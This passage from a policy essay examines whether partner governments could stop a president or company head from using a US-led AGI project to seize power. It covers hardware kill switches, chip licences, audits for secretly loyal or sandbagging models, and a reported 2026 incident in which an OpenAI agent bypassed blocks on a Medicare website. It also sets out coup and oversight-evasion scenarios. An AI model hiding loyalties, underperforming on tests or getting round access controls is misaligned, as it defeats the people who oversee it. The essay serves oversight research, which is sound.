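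Encryption works much less well for a model in use. To answer a question, a computer has to do arithmetic with the weights, so it normally needs them unencrypted. Once six founders have approved the model for everyday work, the unencrypted weights are in the memory of machines in every data centre that runs it, and half of those machines are in the United States. Cryptographers can do some calculations on encrypted numbers, but this is far too slow for a large model.

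Training is even harder to protect, because the weights change at every step and whoever runs the training has them before anyone can divide a key. In MacAskill's design, a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which have large operations in the United States, would run the training. Anyone who kept a copy of the weights at this stage would not need the partners' parts of the key.

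*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip features that could protect weights from unauthorised access during training, verify where a chip is, and limit how many chips an operator can connect. If these features worked well enough, even the data centre's owner could not simply copy the weights. The owner could still give the model orders, though, unless the hardware also checked who was using it.

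### What shut-off switches could do on American soil

MacAskill's other physical safeguard is a set of kill switches for the data centres. If the leader of each founding member could use a switch independently, a president attempting a coup would need all eight other leaders to leave theirs unused. That would be a stronger check than any vote in the design.

It would also let any one government stop the whole project during an unrelated dispute. Forethought gives a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in case the United States rejects that. Each founder would own some of the project's chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The partners could then deny a president their chips, but he would keep the American ones. If those made up half of the total, they could still run at least 500,000 copies of a human-level worker, based on the report's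 projection for the largest AI company in 2030.

The half of the computing power outside the United States is the partners' most dependable physical asset, because they can shut it down without new technology. Dutch police, for example, can close a data centre in the Netherlands. But the treaty needs clearer wording to ensure that this half is outside the United States. It puts half of the computing power on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Since the United States is also a founding member, a lawyer could argue that the second half may be there too.

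A remote off-switch for an American data centre is much harder to build, because the president could send soldiers to guard the building and engineers to cut the cable that carries the signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. He therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip from working unless it regularly receives new permission.

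His design puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, and each one controls some simple but essential operation. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, every circuit has a usage allowance of zero and blocks the operation it controls.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
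4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks the operation again.

An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging nearby parts of the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys. If six of the nine founders had to sign, any four could stop every project chip in the United States by refusing. Cutting a cable would not keep the chips running, because it would make them stop sooner.

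This may not work against the American government. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret private group with about a billion dollars. He treats a state that openly attacks chips it possesses as a more ambitious case, and notes that such a state may have helped design or make the chips. The United States would be that kind of attacker, since Nvidia is an American company. The partners would need to audit the design and take apart samples of finished chips to look for hidden changes.

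Licences also leave some time for misuse. Petrie suggests that they should last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work. A president who began a coup just after a renewal could use the chips for those days before they stopped working.

Switches on the project's chips also would not stop the model from running on other chips. A president with a copy of the weights could run the model in commercial data centres, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. To prevent this, nearly all advanced chips would need the same controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a similar licence proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The Center suggests that countries with access to advanced chips coordinate to build such mechanisms into all of them.

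### How ready the hardware is

As of late 2026, this technology is not ready for the job. The think tank told Axios' readers that versions of it exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 kinds of hardware control and rates how close each is to use. It finds that the controls treaties need most are also the least mature, including built-in enforcement and on-chip counters that measure how much computing a chip does. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for wide enough deployment. On that estimate, a programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

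Some simpler tools are already available. Cloud companies' billing records show who uses their chips, and electricity use can reveal a large data centre. Ansari rates both as ready for use, at least for rough detection. They would help partner governments find an undeclared data centre but would not stop anyone from using it.

Designs that could be strong enough are still proposals or early research. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed adding open-source security mechanisms to AI chips so that several countries could control them together, with the goal of resisting tampering by states. The later *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which the chips apply agreed rules, possibly supplemented by discretionary enforcement. For a multinational project, one such rule might be that chips run only models that six founders have signed. The chips would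 then enforce the vote on the model spec, because a retrained copy would lack the signatures and would not run. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a student thesis, presents an experimental hardware module that shuts down or slows AI chips when a trusted outside monitor triggers it.

Ansari argues that a realistic standard is tamper evidence, meaning that inspectors can tell if someone has interfered with a chip. He compares this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Tamper evidence would help the partners less than it helps the parties to most treaties, because a broken seal would show them that a president had taken over the machines, but they would still need some way to stop him.

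Until the hardware improves, partner governments could send inspectors. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale AI training, combines inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, power-use measurements, and reruns of declared work at the inspectors' own facility. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Partner governments could ask for similar rights in American data centres. The inspectors could raise an alarm if guards removed them, which a silent switch could not do, but they could not resist the guards.

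### Which routes to a coup the partners could block

The partners' powers are strongest over the models and computers that belong to the project, so they would be most useful against a secret build-up of force, which relies on these the most. They are weakest where a president already has legal authority. The draft treaty gives the project no say over a member's armed forces, so the partners could not decide whom American robot soldiers obey. They could refuse to supply the project's models for those robots if deployment to a national army counts as a major decision, but refusing would only help if the army had no adequate model of its own.

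| Route to a coup | Partner power that could stop it | What lies outside the project's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command of military AI | Model spec limits and a veto on deployment, if the armed forces use the project's models | National command of the armed forces, and military AI built elsewhere |
| Secretly loyal military AI | Refusal to approve deployment until independent experts have checked the training data and the model | Weapons software that the armed forces or their contractors train themselves |
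| Hacking of military AI | A veto on deploying the strongest hacking tools, if this covers use inside the project | The security of national military networks |
| Rapid secret build-up of force | Shut-off switches, if they work on American soil, and closure of the data centres abroad | Weapons factories and military procurement |
| Conventional or executive coup with AI help | Model spec limits on helping anyone seize power | Courts, elections and police, and AI systems from outside the project |

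## Would partner governments notice a covert attempt?

The case for shared authority assumes that nobody could secretly prepare to seize power, or at least that partner governments would find out in time to object.

A few of the safeguards in MacAskill's design would work even if nobody noticed a covert attempt. If decrypting stored weights takes six founders' parts of a key, a president who wants the weights needs those founders' cooperation. Chips that stop working without a fresh licence also don't depend on detection. But the partners still have to know what they are agreeing to. Six governments might approve a model with a hidden loyalty to the American president if it had passed every test they knew how to run.

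For everything else, the chance of noticing an attempt, d, limits how much the partners can help. If nobody else stops the attempts that the partners miss, the chance of bypass, b, is at least 1 − d. To bring the total risk under 1% in the earlier four-leader example, the partners would have to notice about 96% of attempts and stop every one they noticed.

A plotter might want to hide whom a model is loyal to, how capable it is, or who is using it and for what. Researchers have tested ways to uncover hidden loyalties and capabilities. The best evidence on hidden use comes from an accident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and the government didn't hear about it for almost twelve weeks.

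### Why auditors might fail, and what they would need

Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors looking for a secret loyalty will have weaker AI than the project they are checking, and may not get to see the model's internals or its training data. A lone project makes this worse, because no rival has comparable AI to check it with. Davidson and colleagues also expect detection methods to improve, so they don't claim that a secret loyalty must be harder to find than to insert.

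Their main remedy is to give independent auditors much deeper access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the code that generated the data, and the history of changes to that code. Inserting a loyalty may take unusual techniques, which auditors could spot more easily with the whole record. If a company refuses this much access, Davidson and colleagues suggest that its own staff do the deep audit and outsiders do a shallower one. This would be a poor compromise for partner governments, because the company's auditors might work for the plotter.

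They also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends. A standard formula turns all the model's weights into one short number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different number. Each partner could keep a copy of the number in its own capital and have inspectors recalculate it from the weights in use.

A mismatched fingerprint would show that someone had altered the model. But even if the fingerprint matched, the model could have a loyalty that was already there when training ended, or there could be a second copy of the weights on another machine. The partners would also need to trust whoever recalculates the fingerprint.

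### How well auditors find hidden loyalties

Davidson and colleagues want researchers to build on an auditing exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks's group gave a language model the hidden objective of getting good scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams with different levels of access to the model then investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

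That result is encouraging, but it came from a single model. AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to admit to it. Most of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, have nothing to do with coups, but one is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

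Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write large batches of varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For the hardest group, the average across all the tools was only 22.2%.

A real audit could do better or worse than these figures suggest. Ten guesses is generous, because a government could hardly accuse the American president on the basis of ten theories, nine of them wrong. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to use the evidence it had. When it could read summaries of tests by a separate auditing program, its success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it relied on the program's leads and explored less. A stronger investigator would probably do better, though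 if the audited model were stronger too, it might be better at hiding its loyalty.

As an illustration only, suppose partner governments noticed 58% of attempts and stopped all of those. With four leaders who must agree, the total risk would be about 8.5%. That is less than half the 20% risk with one government in charge, but more than fifty times the 0.16% in MacAskill and Hadshar's model.

The experiments are also relevant to what access the partners should bargain for, because looking inside the weights has been less useful than one might expect. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped with some models, but the best outside questioning worked better. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that knew something and denied it. The internal tools consistently helped, but the best outside method helped more.

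Training data looks more valuable. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* came closer to the real danger than AuditBench did, because its models served one particular politician. When the auditors didn't know which politician, none of five fixed questioning methods exposed the loyalty in 30 tries per method on each model. When they did know, the best method exposed it in 17% of tries.

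That rate is for a single try. If tries were independent, an auditor who made ten would have about an 84% chance of detecting the loyalty at least once. Partner governments could also guess whom to ask about, since only a few people would be in a position to build a loyalty into the project's models. They could check for loyalty to the president, the project's director and the security chief in an afternoon. But in another set of models from the same study, no method exposed the loyalty in more than about 3% of tries, even when the auditors knew the politician's name.

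Lamerton and Roger also had an AI monitor rate 100 samples from each training set for how concerning they were. In each of the three sets with the fewest poisoned samples, the monitor gave its top rating to between three and seven samples. Between a third and five-sevenths of these were poisoned, depending on the set. The numbers are small, but false alarms matter less here because one confirmed sample is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this check as well.

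The check works only if the partners see the data that the project actually used. Inspectors could help by rerunning part of the declared training on their own machines, as *Article VII* proposes for other work.

Developers already do some auditing of this kind. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company looked for hidden goals, among other things, in Claude Opus 4 before releasing it, and has since built AI agents to do such work. But Anthropic was auditing its own model, and if the head of a company were plotting the coup, partner governments would need auditors who didn't report to him.

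### Can a model hide what it can do?

Partner governments might also vote on a model without knowing how powerful it is. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues pointed out that developers didn't have to disclose what their internal models could do. A leader could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors can detect models that deliberately underperform. Most of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, the sort of body a partner government would send. One team prepared three honest models and two that underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify the two. They could question the models, inspect their internals and compare them with a weaker model.

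The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and missed one of the cheats. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing. The study had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to give a reliable detection rate. But it shows that false alarms can be as much of a problem as missed cheats. The team that prepared the models had given some of the honest ones odd but harmless habits, which made them look suspicious. A partner that made three false accusations against the United States would have trouble getting a later one taken seriously.

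The same study had better results in measuring capability. Training a cheating model on one correct example of the task restored its full performance every time. Improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been cheating, because some honest models improved too. But before a vote on deployment, partner governments mainly need to know what the model can do, and they could insist on a little of this training before every test. They would need the legal right and the technical access to train the model, which is more than customers usually get.

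They would also need correct examples. In the exercise, a stronger AI model supplied these as a substitute for answers that people might write. If the project's newest model is the most capable in the world, no stronger model exists to supply them, and for some tasks no human expert could write them either.

Taylor and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. By the end of 2025, leading models could sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so good behaviour in front of inspectors is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this would miss a model that its developer had directly trained to underperform, because the model wouldn't need to write down a plan.

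All of these methods work only if the partners have access to the model. If a president or company head keeps a new model to himself, the partners have nothing to test. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to report the capabilities of internal models too, and auditors to have enough access to verify the reports.

### Who is using the models, and for what?

A plotter who has an ordinary, well-behaved model might still misuse it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that projects log how people use their AI and later review the logs alongside each user's role and duties. They also recommend telling trusted outsiders who is using the systems for sensitive purposes such as military work and AI research, what they are using them for, and how much computing power they are using. A treaty could give partner governments a right to this information.

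A covert attempt would be hard to spot in the logs, because much of the work that would help a coup looks like legitimate work. People look for security holes to fix them as well as to exploit them, and a president's staff may lawfully ask for help with lobbying. Some suspicious patterns would only appear across many separate sessions.

There may also be too many logs for a small partner country to check more than a sample, even if it has every legal right to see them. After its agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI reviewed its own records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was using about 7,000 dedicated AI chips to go through around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. At that rate, a year of review would cost over US$180 million.

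### How Australia found out about a breach

The Medicare case shows how Australia, a US ally, learned that an American company's AI had misbehaved. Nobody was plotting anything, and no agreement required OpenAI to share its records with the Australian government. But Australia would be one of the nine founding members in MacAskill's design.

On 18 June 2026 in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a Medicare statistics website blocked some of its requests. The agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models, got around the blocks and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The information it saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's Deputy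 Prime Minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor".

The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below follow the reconstruction in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of old agent runs | 54 |
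| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to warn of the incident. The company had sent its warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs. It told ITPro that it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

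A duty to report promptly would have cut at most 29 of the 83 days. The other 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, even though its own agent was responsible and the evidence was in its own records. The Australians had missed it too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that investigators would also look into why. Kwon agreed with the inquiry's suggestion that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

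The first account also turned out to be incomplete. In September, Albanese mentioned three other websites that the agents might have visited, and Marles said those visits appeared entirely normal. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also warned more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with its agents. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

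In some ways the partners in an AGI project would be better placed than Australia was. They would have agreed channels for warnings, and a coup would leave more traces than one night's visit to an old statistics website. But OpenAI did eventually send the email, and someone preparing a coup wouldn't send one. The partners would have to find the evidence themselves or hear about it from an insider, perhaps an evaluator stationed at the company.

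### What the partners would see, and what they might miss

Partner governments would almost certainly notice an open change of rules. A president who wants to rewrite the fundamental parts of the model spec has to put the change to a vote. If he ignores the vote, expels the inspectors or orders his armed forces by decree to put robots under his personal command, the partners will hear about it quickly, and their difficulty will be deciding what to do in the time they have.

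Partner governments would probably notice if someone took over a large share of the project's computing power. Other members would find their own work had slowed, and the partners could count the machines in their own countries.

Smaller diversions would be harder to notice. In a project that could run a million copies of a human-level worker, one percent of the computing power would be enough for ten thousand of them. The electricity bill wouldn't change, because the same chips would be running a different task. Even a large allocation might not look odd if it had a respectable label. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI's work on making its models behave as intended now takes up a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power. The partners would have to know what the chips were doing, as well as how many were in use, to find a secret programme behind a label like that.

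On present evidence, partner governments would be most likely to miss a loyalty built into a model during training, especially if they could only question the finished model. They might also miss a private copy of the weights or a new model that only a few people knew about.

With detection rates this low, a partner government that waits for proof of a secret loyalty will usually approve the model. Partners could partly compensate by refusing to approve any model whose training data and code their auditors haven't seen. Under the rules in MacAskill's main text, four founders could block a deployment on those grounds without accusing anyone. A plotter would then have to show the auditors the data and code or go without approval, and the partners would notice if he deployed the model widely without it.

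Oversight by partner governments wouldn't help much against an executive coup. If a president's staff asked an already approved model for advice on packing the courts, the logs might look like ordinary legal work.

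## Could partner governments act in time?

Partner governments might uncover an attempt to seize power and still be too late to stop it. Their oversight works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the seizure is irreversible,

with every clock starting when the plotter starts work. A seizure becomes irreversible when the partners have no means left to undo it, for example because the plotter's robots hold the capital and he no longer needs anyone else's chips. MacAskill and Hadshar touch on this limit in Forethought's note on world government. They expect a project that reached superintelligence through a large enough intelligence explosion to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else "unless quickly checked by other actors".

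Faster AI progress may shorten the time a plotter needs, but officials in Ottawa and Tokyo would still need about as long as before to read the evidence, ask their lawyers and agree on a response. If AI progress ran ten times faster, AI would advance as much during a 30-day consultation as it would in 300 days at today's pace. During a delay as long as the 83 days that passed before OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach, it would make more than two years of progress at today's pace.

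Partners could save some time by having AI analysts read the evidence, or by authorizing officials stationed at the project to object immediately. But one official is easier to deceive or bully than a whole cabinet, and the partners' AI might be much weaker than the plotter's.

### How fast could AI progress become?

If AI systems can do AI research, they can find better algorithms, which make them better researchers, and so on. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

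In later modelling for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance of better software compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten years into less than a year. These estimates depend on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how quickly returns diminish after that, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

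The ceiling is especially speculative. Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the results. In the comments on the paper, he accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, so the 20% figure may be too low.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if AI developers added no more staff or chips. In their basic model, this happens if

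s + a × c > 1.

A 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the discovery of further improvements by s%. It also makes AI a% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up discovery by c%, so the total speed-up is s + ac percent. Progress accelerates if this total is above one, and the acceleration fades if it is below one. With invented values of 0.4 for s, 0.5 for a and 0.8 for c, the total is 0.8. If c rose to 1.4 because AI had become a more useful researcher, the total would be 1.1.

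To test this condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI models. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, compared with about four for a 15% gain. On these figures, the feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, but they think it has been getting stronger. They call the calibration tentative.

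A shortage of chips for experiments could keep the feedback weak, because a million AI researchers would have to share the developer's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. Data could also run short, or AI might lack the judgement to choose good research questions. However, two of these researchers write in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a rapid and long acceleration.

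Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI improves much more at AI research than at other work. Partner governments would then have more time than the headline pace of AI progress suggests, because a plotter mainly needs help with things like weapons, hacking and persuasion.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation that includes the wider economy. AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Partner governments could consult each other many times in six years, but AI could become dangerous long before then.

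### How fast is progress now?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As reported in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Human researchers were still in control and mostly used AI as an assistant.

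In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But the company's models improved only about twice as fast, so either the staff overestimated the benefit or something other than their productivity limited progress.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

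Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval includes values above and below two, so the measured rate alone doesn't show whether she is right.

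Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks fully automated self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Both interpret METR's findings about a single company, so their agreement adds little evidence.

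Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* show rapid improvement from a lower base. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work.

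None of this is close to a tenfold speed-up. At METR's central estimate, a 30-day consultation spans about 57 days' worth of progress at the pace before October 2025, which partner governments could probably tolerate.

Partner governments should worry more about how long outsiders take to find out what is happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days after that date, even though it had been invited in and had extensive access to private data.

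The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If the partners had taken 30 days to discuss each model, they would often have finished shortly before the next one arrived.

### Could the project afford to pause?

Supporters of a multinational project can reply that it need not move as fast as the technology allows. If MacAskill's project had a large lead, it could pause while its members deliberated.

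How long the project could pause depends on how fast its rivals are moving. If it were one year ahead of its closest rival at today's pace, it could stop for about twelve 30-day consultations before the rival caught up. If the rival became three times as fast, the project would have time for only four, and if the rival stole the weights, the lead might disappear. The partners would also need their own information about rivals, because a president who wanted less scrutiny could exaggerate how close China was.

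A pause also needs the lead government's agreement, because the draft treaty gives the partners no general power to stop work. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump disagreed. If a president took that view while leading a multinational project, a large lead would not give the partners much time.

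A president acting in good faith could use the project's lead to consult partner governments properly, but a plotter would have no reason to. A larger lead would also make sole access to the project's best model more valuable to him, and pausing the training of new models wouldn't stop him from using existing ones.

### How much time would each route leave?

An executive coup leaves partner governments the most time, because elections happen on fixed dates, courts take months to hear cases, and legislatures have to pass laws. But AI could speed up the work between these steps. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes while leaving his friends alone. He could also replace officials in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions, with AI systems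 loyal to him.

The partners might therefore have months or years and still never act. Each step may look lawful and domestic, and none may seem worth a break with the United States on its own. Allies avoid commenting on things like a new judge or a tax investigation. In terms of the inequality, the time to decide is too long, however slowly AI improves.

The president could also shorten the process. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, he stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers. The partners might then have only days to work out who was responsible.

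The need for factories and materials slows a secret military build-up. Davidson and colleagues think AI from a single project could do more of the thinking behind military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, but the weapons would still have to be made. They don't estimate how long that would take, but they cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that larger-scale production could bring this below $1. Cheap robot labour would remove one limit on production, though a new factory would still need machines, metal and electricity.

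How long partner governments would have to notice a plot depends heavily on how quickly robots could build more robots. A plotter who had 1,000 robots and wanted 100,000, for example, would need between six and seven doublings. If each doubling took a year, the partners would have more than six years to notice, but if each took a month, they would have less than seven months. This assumes that the plotter starts small and needs a large force. Sixty troops were enough for a coup in Dahomey, and a few thousand small drones might be enough in a modern capital.

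A coup leader may not have to build new factories. In another of the report's scenarios, a company already owns a huge industrial base when its chief executive orders its robots to make an army of tiny drones. Davidson and colleagues therefore want oversight of a factory to depend on what it could produce, whatever its owner says it is for. Partner governments that waited for the first weapons to appear could lose most of the time they have to act.

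A coup carried out through hacking or secretly loyal AI weapons could leave partner governments only hours to respond, too little time for long consultation. Once an army has widely deployed such weapons, whoever secretly controls them can order a coup at any time. A hacker could attack many military systems at once.

Both methods need long preparation, though, possibly months or years. A plotter has to build the loyalty into a model and get that model into weapons, or find enough weaknesses to take over much of an army. The partners' best chance of stopping him is during that time. If they miss it, only protections already in place will help.

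### Why locks cope with speed better than vetoes

Encrypted weights stay locked whether the partners are still deciding what to do or nobody has noticed an attempt. Faster AI progress doesn't shorten the time the partners have to decide, although it might help a president break the encryption.

If the partners rely on a protest, a penalty or an off-switch, the seizure of power continues until somebody acts. They have to notice it, decide what to do and put their decision into effect before the seizure becomes irreversible.

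| Measure | What happens if the partners do nothing | What a fast plotter could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that stay locked without consent | The model stays unusable | Copies made before encryption |
| Chips that need regular licences | The chips stop when the licence runs out | The time left on the current licence |
| Remote off-switch | The chips keep running | The time before someone uses it |
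| Penalty that needs a vote | The seizure continues | The whole consultation |
| Ban on exports of chip-making equipment | The seizure continues | The chips he already has |

The rule that major decisions need two-thirds of the votes can protect against a fast seizure of power only if hardware enforces it. Under the rule, no one may run a model until the partners give permission, but if American staff have the unencrypted weights, they can run it anyway. The partners would then have to find out and respond before the seizure succeeded.

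Chip licences fall somewhere in between, because the chips keep running until the current licence expires. If AI progress were ten times faster, three days left on a licence would allow as much progress as 30 days at today's pace. Requiring several governments' consent would also slow research and commercial releases in ordinary times.

Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar for weapons. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could require approval from several people, and a court could have a chance to veto unlawful ones. The weapons wouldn't move without approval, so nobody would have to rush to stop an illegal order. This would help against a president who openly ordered a coup, but secretly loyal weapons might ignore the rule. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend a hard-coded remote off-switch, which doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. Somebody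 would have to use the switch within hours, so they would need the authority to do it without calling a meeting.

Locks do little against a gradual executive coup that uses models the partners have already approved. The members could agree in advance that the licences for the project's chips would lapse if the lead government postponed a national election or defied its highest court. The chips would then stop unless the partners chose to renew the licences, so the partners would not need the courage to act against an ally. But a careful president could avoid the listed events, and the United States would have to accept the list before anyone knew which president it might be used against.

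## Could people inside the project get round the partner governments?

Encrypted weights and chip licences protect the partner governments only if nobody inside the project can bypass them. Even if the partners vote against deploying a model, anyone whose account has the right permissions can still run it, and a few people decide who gets those accounts.

The case for shared authority assumes that no insider can use, copy or alter the models without the partners' agreement. In a US-led project, most of the people best placed to do so would be American or work for an American company.

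### Who could reach what

The contractor's executives would have the widest access, because they would hire the engineers who train the models and decide what those engineers work on. Davidson and colleagues think that even if the project restricted its strongest capabilities, a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. He might ask for a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions with few of the usual safeguards. AI companies already let employees use such models. Safeguards that make the public model refuse to help with a coup would not stop someone with access to this version.

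Even if senior officials of the lead government never log in themselves, they could appoint the people who do. Davidson and colleagues expect that heads of state and military leaders could demand access in the name of national security, and that employees would struggle to stop them. Officials also decide what to keep secret. The United States already marks some intelligence as not releasable to foreign nationals. If the project's security chief applied the same rule to a new model, the partners' staff would lose access to it. The chief could say, perhaps sincerely, that the rule was meant to protect the model from spies.

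Some technical staff could change a model before anyone tests it, and system administrators can often change permissions and records. But most engineers can access only part of the system, and their colleagues see much of what they do. Technical staff are also the project's best witnesses because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the teams who work directly with the models will be the first to know about a new danger.

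The host state's police and armed forces can reach the building, its power supply and the people in it. They may not know how to run the model, but they can threaten someone who does. The government also has legal powers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US executive compel companies to accept certain contracts and control the supply of materials, although lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend without Congress or the courts. The partners would notice a raid on a data centre, but they might not notice an order to the contractor that looked lawful.

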